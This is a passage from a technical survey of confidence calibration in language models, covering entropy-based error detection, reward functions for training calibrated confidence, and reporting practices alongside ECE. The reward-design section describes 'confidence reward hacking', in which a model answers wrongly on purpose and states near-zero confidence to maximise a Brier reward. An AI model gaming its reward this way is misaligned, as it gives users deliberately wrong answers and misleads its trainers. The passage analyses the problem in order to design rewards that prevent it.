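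The method also works on hosted chat models, though less reliably. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) sampled five answers to each of 130 prompts and used the entropy of the answers to measure uncertainty. The AUROC for detecting errors was 0.643 for GPT-4o, 0.793 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.799 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.750 for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-4o made few errors, so its 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.514 to 0.768.

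Part of this result came from tasks where the method used the grading itself. For prompts with a formatting rule, such as how to lay out a list, Arana and colleagues recorded only whether each sample followed the rule and measured the entropy of those results. The AUROC on these tasks was 0.963, but a program that can check the rule can find errors without an uncertainty score. The AUROCs for multiple-choice questions (0.656) and mathematics problems (0.680) better indicate how useful the method is.

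Five samples can produce only seven different entropy values, and most right answers in this study had an entropy of zero. A zero is still useful if few wrong answers also have one. More samples would give finer distinctions.

### Training a model to report calibrated confidence

Training that rewards only correct answers gives a model no reason to lower its stated confidence when it is unsure. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, analyse rewards that also depend on the stated confidence $c$. A right answer earns $f(c)$ and a wrong one $g(c)$, so an answer with a probability $p$ of being right earns on average

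$$E(c, p) = p\,f(c) + (1-p)\,g(c).$$

The expected reward should be highest when $c = p$, so that the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. But that condition alone doesn't ensure that the model gives its best answer. If the reward is the negative Brier score, then $f(c) = -(1-c)^2$ and $g(c) = -c^2$, and an honest report earns $-p(1-p)$ on average. With $p = 0.6$, that average is −0.24. The model could get almost 0 by giving an answer that is almost certainly wrong and stating a confidence near 0. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking and report that it can occur in practice.

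Adding 1 point for a right answer removes the incentive. An honest report then earns $p - p(1-p) = p^2$ on average, which increases with $p$, so the model always benefits from choosing the answer most likely to be right. If the Brier penalty has a weight of $k$, the expected reward is

$$p - k\,p(1-p) = p\,\big(1 - k(1-p)\big).$$

When $k$ is above 1, this is negative for small $p$, and the model again does better by answering wrongly on purpose. Tan and colleagues therefore require $k \le 1$.

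The same reward can be derived from the stated penalties of Kalai and colleagues, in which a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. Suppose a model answers whenever its confidence $c$ is above the threshold $t$. Averaging over all thresholds with a weight of $w(t) = 2(1-t)$ gives

$$f(c) = \int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 1 - (1-c)^2, \qquad g(c) = -\int_0^c 2t\,dt = -c^2.$$

This is the Brier reward with 1 point added for a right answer. Training with it therefore rewards a model for stating a confidence that would lead to good decisions at every threshold. Other weights give more importance to particular thresholds. Tan and colleagues show that the choice of weights can penalize overconfidence more or less than underconfidence, and that trained models tend to change accordingly.

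Such training can work, as the Brier reward did in tests by Luo and colleagues, but it can also fail. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes an attempt to train Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence that matches the agreement among its sampled answers. The pre-registered experiment gave a negative result, and the training worked only after a later change to the method.

### Results to publish beside ECE

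A study can reveal saturation by reporting the share of answers with the most common score, separately for right and wrong answers. Reporting only the share at 100 would miss saturation in a model whose score is always 90. The number of distinct scores is also useful because it limits the levels of coverage a threshold can reach.

For a saturated score, AUROC with ties counted as half is much safer than Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, which leaves ties out. In the example of 1,000 answers, every untied pair is in the right order, so gamma is 1, but AUROC is only 0.517.

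Cacioli proposes a screening test to run before any calibration. It rejects a score that has fewer than three distinct values or puts more than 95% of answers on the same side of 0.5. Both rules can reject useful scores. On two-option questions, the probability of the chosen option is never below 0.5, so the test would reject this score however well it ranked the answers. A score with two values can also separate right from wrong answers perfectly, as in one of the imaginary share-price models. Checking AUROC together with the share of answers at the most common value avoids these mistakes.

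Studies of stated confidence should also report how often the model gives a usable rating. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), rewording the prompt caused Mistral-7B to give a readable confidence on only 0.2% of movie-review questions and 0.6% of news questions. An ECE calculated from so few answers is weak evidence about the rest. The accuracy of the unrated answers matters too, because it can be lower or higher than that of the rated ones. Gemma 4's answers without a valid rating were less accurate than the others, while in Cacioli's tests ratings were missing more often for right answers (18.8%) than for wrong ones (10.1%).
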